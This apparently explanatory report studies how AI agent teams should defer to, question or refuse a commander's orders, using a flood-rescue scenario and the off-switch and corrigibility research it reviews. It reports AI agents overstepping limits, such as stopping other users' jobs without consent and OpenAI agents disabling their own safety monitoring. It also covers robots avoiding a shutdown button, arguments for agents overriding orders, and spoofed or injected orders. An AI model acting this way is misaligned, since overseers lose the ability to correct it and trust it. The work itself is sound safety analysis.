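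| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release queue | Share of best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, with group meals and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

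The teams failed in different ways. In the computing task, many agents in large groups never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher. Similarly, a fire-service agent that took a police boat without permission might save more people overall, but other services would probably stop lending it their boats.

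In the meal and travel tasks, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placed the order before reading the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 46 per cent succeeded without any change and 73 per cent when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. A drone could likewise check for new orders before any step it can't undo.

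The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of divided loyalty. The team also had more members than the single agent, and its information was scattered, while the single agent saw every request in one place. Either difference could cause failures even if all the agents served the same person. The remedies are more useful to a commander. In the release queue, the team reached 97 per cent when its agents knew the manager's order of priority and a lead agent dropped the last item. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead. In the computing task, a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent when there were four or eight users, but not when there were 16. Several services could therefore keep their own agents if they first agreed on one person to set the priorities.

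### The price of checking

Every check delays genuine orders as well as false ones. Let *p* be the probability that an order is false, *L* the loss from obeying a false one, *c* the loss for each minute that a genuine change is late, and *t* the minutes a check takes. Checking is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × c × t

Suppose an unsigned order has a 10% chance of being false, calling the commander back takes three minutes, and each minute of delay loses 1 point.

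| Order | Loss if false | Expected loss without checking | Expected loss from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a spare camera to the hospital | 2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Leave the school for the hospital | 40 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Fly through the corridor | 90 | 9 | 2.7 |

The drone should turn the camera at once and call back to check the other two orders. A valid signature might lower *p* to 0.01, which would reduce the expected losses without checking to 0.4 for the hospital and 0.9 for the corridor. The drone should then obey both orders without calling. Software can check a signature in a fraction of a second, so signatures are by far the quickest protection, but they work only as long as the keys are safe.

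The formula treats *p* as fixed, but someone who wants to deceive the team can choose when to send a false order. If the team skipped the call back whenever the radio was slow, that person would have a reason to send false orders at those times. It would be safer to keep the call back and set off while waiting, as with an ambiguous order, but leave the boats where they are until the commander confirms.

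Published tests mostly measure whether models are too trusting. McCauley and colleagues included tasks with no conflict, but the tool text in those tasks contained no inserted instructions, so they don't measure how often a model would refuse a genuine order relayed by a teammate. A model could get a perfect score for resisting tool text and still refuse such an order, leaving drone C searching the wrong streets.

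## When should agents object to an order or refuse it?

Suppose drone A receives a clear order with a valid signature, "Prioritise the school". But its camera shows an empty school and a crowd on a roof two streets away, and its software estimates that obeying will leave people in danger. The drone could obey anyway, fly to the roof instead, or tell the commander what it has seen and let them decide. Research on whether machines will let people switch them off provides a precise way to compare these choices.

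### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a human and a robot that wants only what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*
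- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (*U*) or switches the robot off (0).

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action only when it does some good. If the human says yes, the robot does what it would have done anyway. If the human says no, the robot avoids a mistake. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever *U* could be either positive or negative. A robot that was certain of *U* would gain nothing by waiting, and even a small chance of human error would give it a reason to bypass the human. It would also have no reason to allow a random switch-off, such as one caused by lightning, because a random event carries no information about what the human wants.

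For drone A, let obeying the order be worth 0. Flying to the roof is worth +6 with probability 0.7, because the people there have no other help. With probability 0.3 it is worth −8, because a boat is already on its way to them and there are people inside the school whom the camera can't see. Going to the roof without asking is worth

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8

A commander who never erred would approve the plan only in the good case, so letting them decide would be worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If the commander makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, it is worth

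4.2(1 − e) − 2.4e = 4.2 − 6.6e

| Commander's error rate | Go to the roof without asking | Let the commander decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Deferring is better as long as the commander errs less than about 36 per cent of the time, but this threshold depends heavily on the drone's confidence in the plan. If its software estimated a 0.95 chance that the plan was good, the drone would defer only to a commander who erred less than about 7 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also accept that some people shouldn't be able to switch an agent off, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car.

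The value of asking also depends on the type of mistake the commander makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less often when more is at stake, which may not be true of a tired commander in a flood. A commander who is too busy to listen might say no to every proposal. Asking would then be worth 0, because the drone would always obey the original order. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

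The game also treats the human's answer as free and immediate. If each minute of waiting loses 1 point and the commander errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is better only if the answer comes within about 1.7 minutes. (If no answer can come at all, the drone has to fall back on disciplined initiative.)

### When the agent is wrong about the commander's aims

An order can look like a mistake to an agent that doesn't know what the commander cares about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a simulated robot that tries to work out a human's preferences from a series of orders. Each action has several features, such as how long it takes, and the robot has to estimate how much weight the human gives each one.

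"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well as one that always obeys. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, it does better, but only by disobeying some orders. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

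Drone A's model might include only flight time and the number of people in view. If the commander chooses the school because it has the only dry landing site, no weighting of those two features would make the order look sensible. The drone would wrongly conclude that the commander had made a mistake, because its model leaves out landing sites.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect when a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how many it would have chosen to follow. Unless its model accounts for nearly all of them, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. A flood commander may not give ten orders in a whole mission, so a drone team would need to run the trial during exercises. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually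 decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a more basic fault, a programming error in the robot's goals. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's goals while helping them. In Carey's example, a safe course is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The human knows which. In 10 per cent of cases, the robot has a sign error that makes the −50 look like +54, so it takes the risky course whatever the human says. It therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, which is enough to make the average result negative.

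Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no incentive to obey. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the game is worth 0.9 to the human, because a working robot earns 1 and the human shuts down a faulty one before it does any harm. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route and the loss returns.

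Carey then changed the robot's reward for shutting down. A large reward made even a working robot shut down needlessly. Compensating the robot for what it would lose by shutting down, as Armstrong had proposed, worked only if avoiding the button carried a small penalty. If avoiding the button brought even a tiny benefit, the robot avoided it.

The off-switch game shows that a well-designed agent would choose to defer, but a commander most needs the switch when the agent is not well designed. Carey therefore argues for shutdown systems that rely on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. On a drone, the module could be a separate program that carries out "stop" or "come home" and that the planner can't override. The system would still have to prevent the planner from flying the drone behind a hill where the command can't reach it.

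### When the commander lacks information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code that will delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

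| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" and says nothing else, the user's best strategy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user shares its goal and never makes mistakes.

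Giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant's best policy was to ask every time if the user knew only the first digit of the version number, but to ask about only one type of code if the user knew the whole number.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, it can always defer without losing anything. If the link is good enough, Drone A should send the picture of the roof, not just "Request permission to leave the school." If the link can carry only a few words, the conflict remains, and sending slightly more information can even make the best policy less deferential.

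These results concern the policy with the highest average payoff, which isn't necessarily the one a commander should want. In the file example, a commander might reasonably accept the 0.75-point loss from always asking, because the calculation assumes that the assistant has the right goals, and Carey's example shows how much harm an assistant with the wrong goals can do.

### When the whole team makes the same mistake

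The off-switch game has only one robot. If drones A, B and C run the same software and see the same roof, they will all reach the same conclusion. Each may calculate that leaving the school is worth 1.8, but one drone is enough to guide the boats to the roof, so the other two add nothing if the plan is good. If it is bad, all three have left the school and the team loses 8 points for each. The team's expected value is

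0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 24 = −3

A departure from orders that makes sense for one drone can therefore be a bad idea for a team of identical ones.

The commander also shouldn't treat three matching objections as three separate opinions. Suppose each drone is right 70 per cent of the time and the commander has no other evidence. If the drones made their mistakes independently and all three agreed, the probability that they were right would rise to about 93 per cent. If they share the same software and the same view, the probability stays at 70 per cent. An objection from the ground robot, which has different sensors, would give the commander more information.

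Teams can also fail to object at all. Some of the agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied noticed a safety problem and left it for someone else to handle. To avoid both problems, one agent could collect the team's objections and send the commander a single message listing the separate observations behind them.

### Intelligent disobedience or strict control?

A guide dog will refuse to cross a road if a car is coming, even if its handler tells it to go. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI teammates need the same ability, because a strictly obedient one can't contribute what it knows better than its human partner. The argument uses five steps from earlier work by Mirsky and Stone. In the flooded town, they might work like this:

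1. **Global objectives.** The ground robot has standing goals, such as keeping people safe.
2. **Local objectives.** The commander tells it to reach the school quickly.
3. **Plan recognition.** The robot infers that the commander expects it to use the footbridge.
4. **Consistency check.** The robot finds that the footbridge will collapse under its weight, and there are people sheltering below.
5. **Mediation.** It proposes another route, asks the commander or, if necessary, overrides the order.

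The third step lets an agent object before an order becomes dangerous. In Mirsky's example, a guide robot's handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. The robot can suggest another route while there is still time to take it.

Mirsky also describes how disobedience could increase with autonomy. At a low level, a robot vacuum refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path. At a high level, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to move explosives away from a fire. Mirsky considers disobedience at this higher level beyond current technology. For now, Mirsky would limit research by assuming that the agent and its human teammates share the same objectives, setting clear boundaries on the agent's autonomy, and keeping human designers in ultimate control.

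Some of the examples show why people might object to agents disobeying them. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the correction. The user may be a lawyer with a good reason for the wording, in which case the software has overridden a better-informed decision. Mirsky also acknowledges that people could trick an agent that is able to disobey into overriding its own safeguards, and that an override may damage trust even if it turns out well.

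The single overriding objective of Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is for humans to keep meaningful control of AI, and models must not try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Models must also accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft was not yet using the code to train its models and planned to revise it after a public consultation and use it from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well models will follow it.

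The case for strict control is that an agent's reasons for disobeying may be wrong in ways that neither it nor the commander can detect in time. Agents can also infer permission that nobody intended to give. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The case against strict control is that commanders make mistakes too, and that closely controlling every action doesn't scale. Hepworth and colleagues argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which people set the machines' purpose and limits.

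The two positions overlap more than their names suggest. Microsoft's code doesn't require blind obedience, since it forbids models to help with biological weapons or offensive cyber operations no matter who asks. Both positions would allow the vacuum to stop for the animal. They differ on the warehouse robot because it does something its operators have forbidden, rather than just refusing an order.

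This seems the right place to draw the line for now. If drone A wrongly declines to fly through the corridor, the commander loses some time and can send another drone, but if it wrongly decides to cross the corridor to save someone, it may bring down a helicopter. The rule is imperfect because doing nothing can also be dangerous. For example, a drone hovering in a helicopter's path shouldn't be free to decline an order to move.

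### Unlawful orders

Human soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998), a soldier who commits a war crime can't use a superior's order as a defence if the order was manifestly unlawful. U.S. military law lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. Lieutenant William Calley argued at his court-martial that he had been following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, but the court convicted him.

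This duty is much narrower than a general permission to disobey harmful orders. A soldier who thinks a lawful order is unwise can say so, but must normally obey if the commander insists. Disciplined initiative doesn't change this, because it applies when the order no longer fits the situation and the commander would want something else. Soldiers also don't calculate the expected benefit before refusing to shoot a prisoner. The law requires them to recognise clearly unlawful orders, and the commander decides the doubtful cases.

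Designers could give a drone team a similar rule, with a short list of things it must never do, no matter who orders them. These can be hard to recognise. Whether an attack is lawful, for example, can depend on whether a person is surrendering, and a drone may not be able to tell. But a completely obedient team would remove a safeguard that armies have now, because a commander who wants to commit a crime needs soldiers who are willing to carry it out.

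Soldiers can also be held accountable in a way that drones can't. A soldier can face a court-martial for wrongly refusing an order or for obeying a criminal one. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, makes responsibility and accountability part of command. Whoever approves the list of forbidden actions should therefore also be accountable for what the drones do under it.

### From reporting to refusing

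Drone A has several options between silent obedience and outright refusal.

| Response | What drone A does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Obeys, and sends the picture of the roof | The commander may not know about the people there |
| Object | Obeys, but says that it expects harm and proposes going to the roof | The drone has a better plan, and obeying for now does little damage |
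| Delay | Says that it will hold off for one minute unless the commander confirms | The next step can't be undone, and an answer is likely in time |
| Decline a part | Goes to the school, but not through the corridor | One part of the order breaks a limit that still applies |
| Refuse | Says that it won't carry out the order, and remains available for others | The whole order requires something the drone must never do |

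The drone should choose the mildest response that prevents the harm. In the roof example, it should probably set off for the school while sending the picture and proposing the alternative. Whatever it chooses, it has to tell the commander straight away. If it quietly slows down because it disagrees, the commander will keep counting on it to search the school and won't send another drone.

Simulations suggest that these intermediate options also make agents better at refusing the right orders. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) trained simulated robots that could obey, refuse in four different styles, ask for clarification or propose a safer alternative. They scored refusals from 0 to 1, and robots scored high only if they refused most of the orders they should have and few of the others. When the robots could not ask for clarification or propose an alternative, the score fell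 from 0.81 to 0.46, and the share of risky orders where obeying led to harm rose from 1.7 to 5.0 per cent.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to rate robots' responses to risky requests, such as lifting a crate that was too heavy. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.8 for robots that obeyed, 6.1 for those that refused and expressed concern, and 6.2 for those that refused and offered an alternative. But every request was clearly dangerous, so the study didn't measure how much trust a robot would lose by refusing a sensible order, which would matter at least as much to a commander.

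### An order not to obey a later order

A commander who expects to make worse decisions under pressure may tell agents in advance to disregard a later order. Suppose the commander says at minute 5, "Keep out of the corridor, even if I tell you later to cross it." At minute 30 the water is rising, and the commander orders A to cross. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus gives his crew a similar advance order when he has them tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him while he can hear the Sirens, however much he begs.

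Normally a later order replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Here, however, the commander had this very situation in mind when giving the earlier order, and it is evidence that the later one may be a mistake. On the other hand, the commander may have learned since then that the helicopters have gone. In the earlier example, crossing was worth 10 if the corridor was open and −90 if it was closed, while going round was worth 8. If *e* is the chance that the order to cross is a mistake, crossing is better only if

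10(1 − e) − 90e > 8

which means that *e* must be below 2 per cent. A commander who has warned the team about their own judgement is unlikely to be that reliable.

The commander can avoid the problem by saying at the start how the limit can be lifted, for example, "Cross only if the helicopter controller agrees." If the commander and the controller each wrongly approve a crossing 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they will both be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If they are using the same outdated map, though, they may make the same mistake. The team also needs to know whether the limit still binds the regional coordinator who takes over from the first commander.

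An agent shouldn't accept every instruction to ignore later orders. If the commander says, "Carry on even if I tell you to stop," and the agent agrees, the commander can no longer order it to stop. The commander may have a good reason, such as fear that someone will steal the handset, but requiring a second person to confirm new objectives would help prevent a thief from redirecting the agent while still letting the commander stop it.

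## What have trials with people and robot teams shown?

A commander may have to answer questions, hear objections and confirm changes while running a mission. Trials with human operators can measure what one person adds to a robot team and how much of that person's attention the team takes up. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* by sending the same kinds of robot on search missions with and without an operator directing them.

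### Sixteen search missions

The robots belonged to an Australian team that had tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which robots search tunnels and caves for hidden objects. Robinson and colleagues analysed the first four missions, which were hour-long runs in natural caves in Queensland. The operators steered robots by hand for less than 4 per cent of the time, mostly to send them somewhere new, and this led to two extra finds. The operators intervened so little that the researchers wondered whether the robots needed directing at all.

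The other 12 missions were a controlled experiment, with half-hour runs over three days at a test site in Brisbane. Two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, took turns operating three or four ground robots. Each course hid 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin that stood in for a survivor. An operator first directed the robots round a course, then watched them search the same course without direction. In these "full autonomy" runs, the robots moved on their own, but the operator still had to confirm each find because the robots' detectors raised so many false alarms.

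| Course | Operator | Found with direction (of 16) | Found without direction (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 |

(The paper's total for the undirected robots is 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.)

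Most of the gap comes from one run. An obstacle on the second course had narrowed a passage, and the undirected robots got stuck in an area with little left to explore. With direction, the first operator's team got past it. But the robots also found 14 objects on that course without direction while the second operator watched, so luck played a part. On this evidence, the operator was useful mainly for preventing a bad run. The scores come from 2022 robots, and robots that handle narrow passages better would need less help.

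The operators' methods are more relevant to a commander who changes priorities. They spent 70 per cent of the mission time in what the team calls directed autonomy. The robots bid for tasks, and each task goes to the robot best placed and equipped for it. The operator can assign a task directly or mark a region as a priority. In the flooded town, an operator could draw a line round the school and let the drones work out which of them should go, with the remaining streets still on the list. The operators in the trial marked areas that they expected to contain more objects, but the purpose of the mission never changed.

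Directing the robots seems to have slowed the operators' response to what the robots found. Operators took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find when they were directing, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were only watching. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Practice may explain some of this difference, because the undirected run always came second and the operator had already seen the objects. The operators also rated directing as more mentally demanding. A commander can't redraw priorities and look at pictures at the same time. Better robots won't change that, and may make it worse by sending more pictures.

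After watching the undirected runs, both operators trusted the robots more and expected to intervene less. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who doubted the robots took manual control, rolled them over and damaged them. But the two operators couldn't always tell why a robot had chosen its route, even when the route turned out well, so it would be hard to tell from a map whether a robot was following a new order or the old one.

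### AI advisers in a Minecraft rescue

In DARPA's ASIST programme (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), software advised human rescue teams. Its Study 3, whose data appeared in 2022, put teams of three in a damaged building in the video game Minecraft. A medic treated victims, an engineer cleared obstacles and a transporter moved the injured. Each team planned for two minutes and searched for 15, then repeated both steps. Six research groups supplied AI advisers. Some teams had a human adviser instead, and others had none.

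Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025), in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, analysed what players said to one another in 222 trials by 111 teams. Their software found 12 recurring topics in the transcripts and grouped the trials into eight clusters by how much each topic came up. Average scores ranged from 421 in the weakest cluster to 635 in the strongest. Trials in the weakest cluster tended to have long periods of inactivity and an uneven split of work and talking. Angrier teams scored lower, and teams whose members were better at reading other people scored higher. Because these findings are about people, they will probably still hold when the software is out of date. They are correlations, though, and don't show that sharing the talking more evenly would raise a team's score.

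The software also identified a trial's cluster correctly 47 per cent of the time from the first tenth of the transcript, and 76 per cent of the time from about the first third. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the clusters were based on whole transcripts, including the part the software had already processed, and because the researchers tested it on the same trials they had used to form the clusters. Seven of the eight clusters consisted mainly of either first or second attempts, so the software was partly detecting practice.

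*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) used the same clusters to study the advice. It split each trial into ten parts and tracked how teams moved between clusters. Teams with each of the six AI advisers moved differently from teams with no adviser, while teams with a human adviser did not differ detectably from them. However, the statistical test is weak because it spreads about 250 moves per adviser over 64 possible combinations and treats moves within the same trial as unrelated.

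It is much less clear that the advice helped. After advice from the University of Southern California's system, teams moved to a better cluster 32.5 per cent of the time and to a worse one 20 per cent of the time, a net gain of 12.5 percentage points. Human advisers had a net gain of 5.5 points, and the other five AI systems had small net losses. But the California system intervened only 80 times, so its net gain amounts to ten interventions. The teams it advised were also weaker, so they had more room to improve, and one of the analysts, David Pynadath, had helped to build it.

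Teams with no adviser did best on one measure. The researchers calculated that these teams would need about eight steps to get from the worst cluster to the best, compared with 11 for teams with the California system and 13 for teams with a human adviser. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute this to an uneven allocation of teams, since none of the unadvised trials fell into the weakest cluster. That may be right, but they judged the quality of the teams from talk during the period when the advisers were giving advice. Advice that disrupted initially equal teams would produce the same numbers.

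The advisers are several years old, so their ranking is weak evidence of what a current system could do. It is more useful for a commander to know that advice can change how a team works without improving it. A drone that reports every doubt about an order is also giving advice, and people have to stop what they are doing to listen.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested much larger teams in mock towns that the US Army uses for training. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time commanded a swarm of small drones and ground robots from a virtual-reality headset. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the commanders' workload during 12 shifts and concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can supervise such a swarm.

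The commander started with a premade plan divided into phases. In the first phase, the swarm usually gathered information. Based on what it found, the commander then launched the next phase or gave new orders. The commander could give an order to particular vehicles, give it to a group, or let software pick suitable vehicles nearby. Naming particular vehicles gave more control but took more time and effort.

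Every five seconds, a program estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. It classed 377 of 12,181 estimates as overload, or 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2). The estimates are rough. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job, but the researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used an average from an earlier model. The noise meter also kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings.

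Finding out what the swarm was doing seems to have been at least as demanding for the commander as telling it what to do. On 16 November, a commander launched the swarm in front of visitors, with 91 physical vehicles available. The highest workload estimate came seven minutes in, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were stuck above the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled by simulated enemies. The longest overload, of more than three and a half minutes, came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Stress and fatigue probably inflated both estimates by raising the commander's heart rate, and the commander's own workload rating during the second was much lower.

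Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so the trials don't show how an ordinary soldier would manage. Other people monitored safety, changed batteries and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. The exercise also didn't compare the swarm with a smaller one.

Equipment caused some of the difficulties. Vehicles lost contact when they were out of sight of the radio base station, and on one windy day the network needed repeated restarts for an hour and a half. Vehicles also blocked one another at launch. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) links this problem to crowded launch zones and GPS errors. If a blockage lasted, the commander had to nudge the vehicle. Better navigation could make that unnecessary, but the commander would still need to know which vehicles were available.

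### Why the limit falls when the order changes

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise well the fan-out. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work that puts it at four to eight partly autonomous robots, far below the hundred at Fort Campbell. The two figures are compatible, because the limit depends on how much attention each robot needs. If each robot needs *a* seconds of attention every *T* seconds, one person can look after at most

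N = T / a

If a drone needs 40 seconds of attention every four minutes, one commander can look after six. With 100 drones, the commander could give each only 2.4 seconds in that time, so the drones would have to do nearly everything themselves.

This formula assumes that the robots' needs are spread out evenly, but a changed order affects the whole team at once. If the commander took 40 seconds to redirect each drone, the last of six would get its order after four minutes and the last of 100 after 67 minutes. A single order to the whole group avoids this queue if software can divide up the work, but some drones may fail to adopt it. If five out of 100 continue the old task and the display shows which five, the commander can correct them in 3 minutes 20 seconds. If the display shows only that all 100 acknowledged the order, the commander has to check every one. So one person may be able to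 supervise a swarm easily on a steady task, yet find it too large to redirect.

The team's size can also change during a mission, for example when drone C regains contact or another service lends its drones. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

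Just after the number of drones increased by two or four, viewers generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant at the new level. Just after a decrease of the same size, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort remained. Both effects disappeared with changes of eight or more. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but viewers were less accurate after an increase of eight and more accurate after a decrease of eight.

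Hunt and colleagues predicted that bigger jumps would move workload further from its usual level. They found that the difference shrank, but they count the prediction as confirmed because they think a big jump makes people start afresh. They also suggest that designers could use large changes to clear leftover workload. This seems unwise for a rescue, since large increases reduced accuracy and some participants found them stressful. Adding drones a few at a time seems safer, although the evidence comes from people who only watched. The researchers point out that software can do most of the watching, and that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

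### What the trials did not change

None of these trials changed the team's purpose partway through and measured how well the team followed. The operators in Brisbane redirected robots, and the commanders at Fort Campbell gave new orders as information came in, but both groups chose when to make these changes and kept the same aim throughout. A trial of changing intent could compare two teams, one told at minute 12 to stop searching and find a broken levee, and the other told to find the levee from the start. None of these trials made such a comparison. The search-and-rescue platform of Prem Maben and colleagues could record an operator's changes of mind, but its published example doesn't include this comparison.

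Research on what agents should show their operators has the same gap. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a U.S. Army review, describes displays that show what the agent plans to do, why, and what it expects to happen, including how likely that is. In simulations of perimeter defence, infantry support and convoy planning, these displays helped operators better judge when to accept an agent's plan and when to reject it. Operators' trust in the agent stayed the same or rose, even when the display showed that the agent had misjudged the situation.

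But each decision in those tests was separate from the one before, which the reviewers called "a frozen slice of time". Operators never had to notice that an earlier plan no longer made sense. Barnes and colleagues describe what a changing mission would require, using the example of a ground robot that falls behind schedule on its way to watch a bridge while the need to watch it becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to speed and see its new plan, or can propose sending an aircraft and ask the agent to work out the consequences. Both options take several exchanges, and the display has to update with each one.

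The trials found that people judge a plan better when they can see the reasons and doubts behind it. This is a finding about human judgement, so it will probably hold for newer machines. The effect may be weaker when the plan changes every few minutes, because reading three levels of explanation takes time. In the flooded town, one line on the screen, "C still searching streets, order not received", might help the commander more than a full account of each drone's reasoning.

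### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let one person direct a mixed fleet in ordinary language. The software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's launch notice of 13 January 2026 (DIU, 2026). DIU offered up to $100 million. Companies had to pass a series of increasingly difficult rounds, and any that failed one would drop out.

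Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose office helped launch the challenge, wanted people to be able to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. This is close to the doctrinal idea of intent, but the sample orders quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) are more limited. One tells five craft to take up a formation, and another tells vehicles to hold their position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second is harder because the software must keep the condition in memory for as long as the order lasts. Neither order states a purpose that would help the vehicles if the order stopped making sense.

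The guidance for companies does address lost contact: the software must work with intermittent links and show operators realistically what they can reach and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This matches the problem at Fort Campbell, where the commander struggled to find out which vehicles were still working. In the flooded town, it would mean not showing drone C on its way to the school just because the commander has ordered it there.

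In a related Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three expendable ones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. According to the company that supplied the software, one operator chose the targets and left the details to the AI. The short public video shows no change of target or lost message, so it is not evidence that the drones can follow a commander whose intent changes.

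On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the Orchestrator programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the evaluation focused on software that can work with many types of vehicle and lets operators "task, manage and understand" them. An official involved in the programme said the new capabilities would reduce operators' workload, but the announcement includes no workload measurements. It also omits how many vehicles one person directed, how often the software misread an order, and how long a fleet took to follow a new one. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the challenge is complete.

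## How can failures of deference and coordination be tested for?

To test the flood team, testers have to change the commander's aim while the drones are working, then record what each agent does next. They can do most of this in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and they can rerun the same flood as often as they like.

### What to vary and what to record

| What the testers vary | Settings |
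|---|---|
| Kind of change | New objective, new priorities, added limit, lifted limit, new facts, new commander |
| Timing | Minute 3, 12 or 25 |
| Clarity | A full restatement, a vague order such as "Prioritise the school", or no announcement |
| Authority | The sender may make this change, or may not |
| Radio | Good (every agent hears the change), or poor (only drone A hears it, and messages between agents arrive late) |

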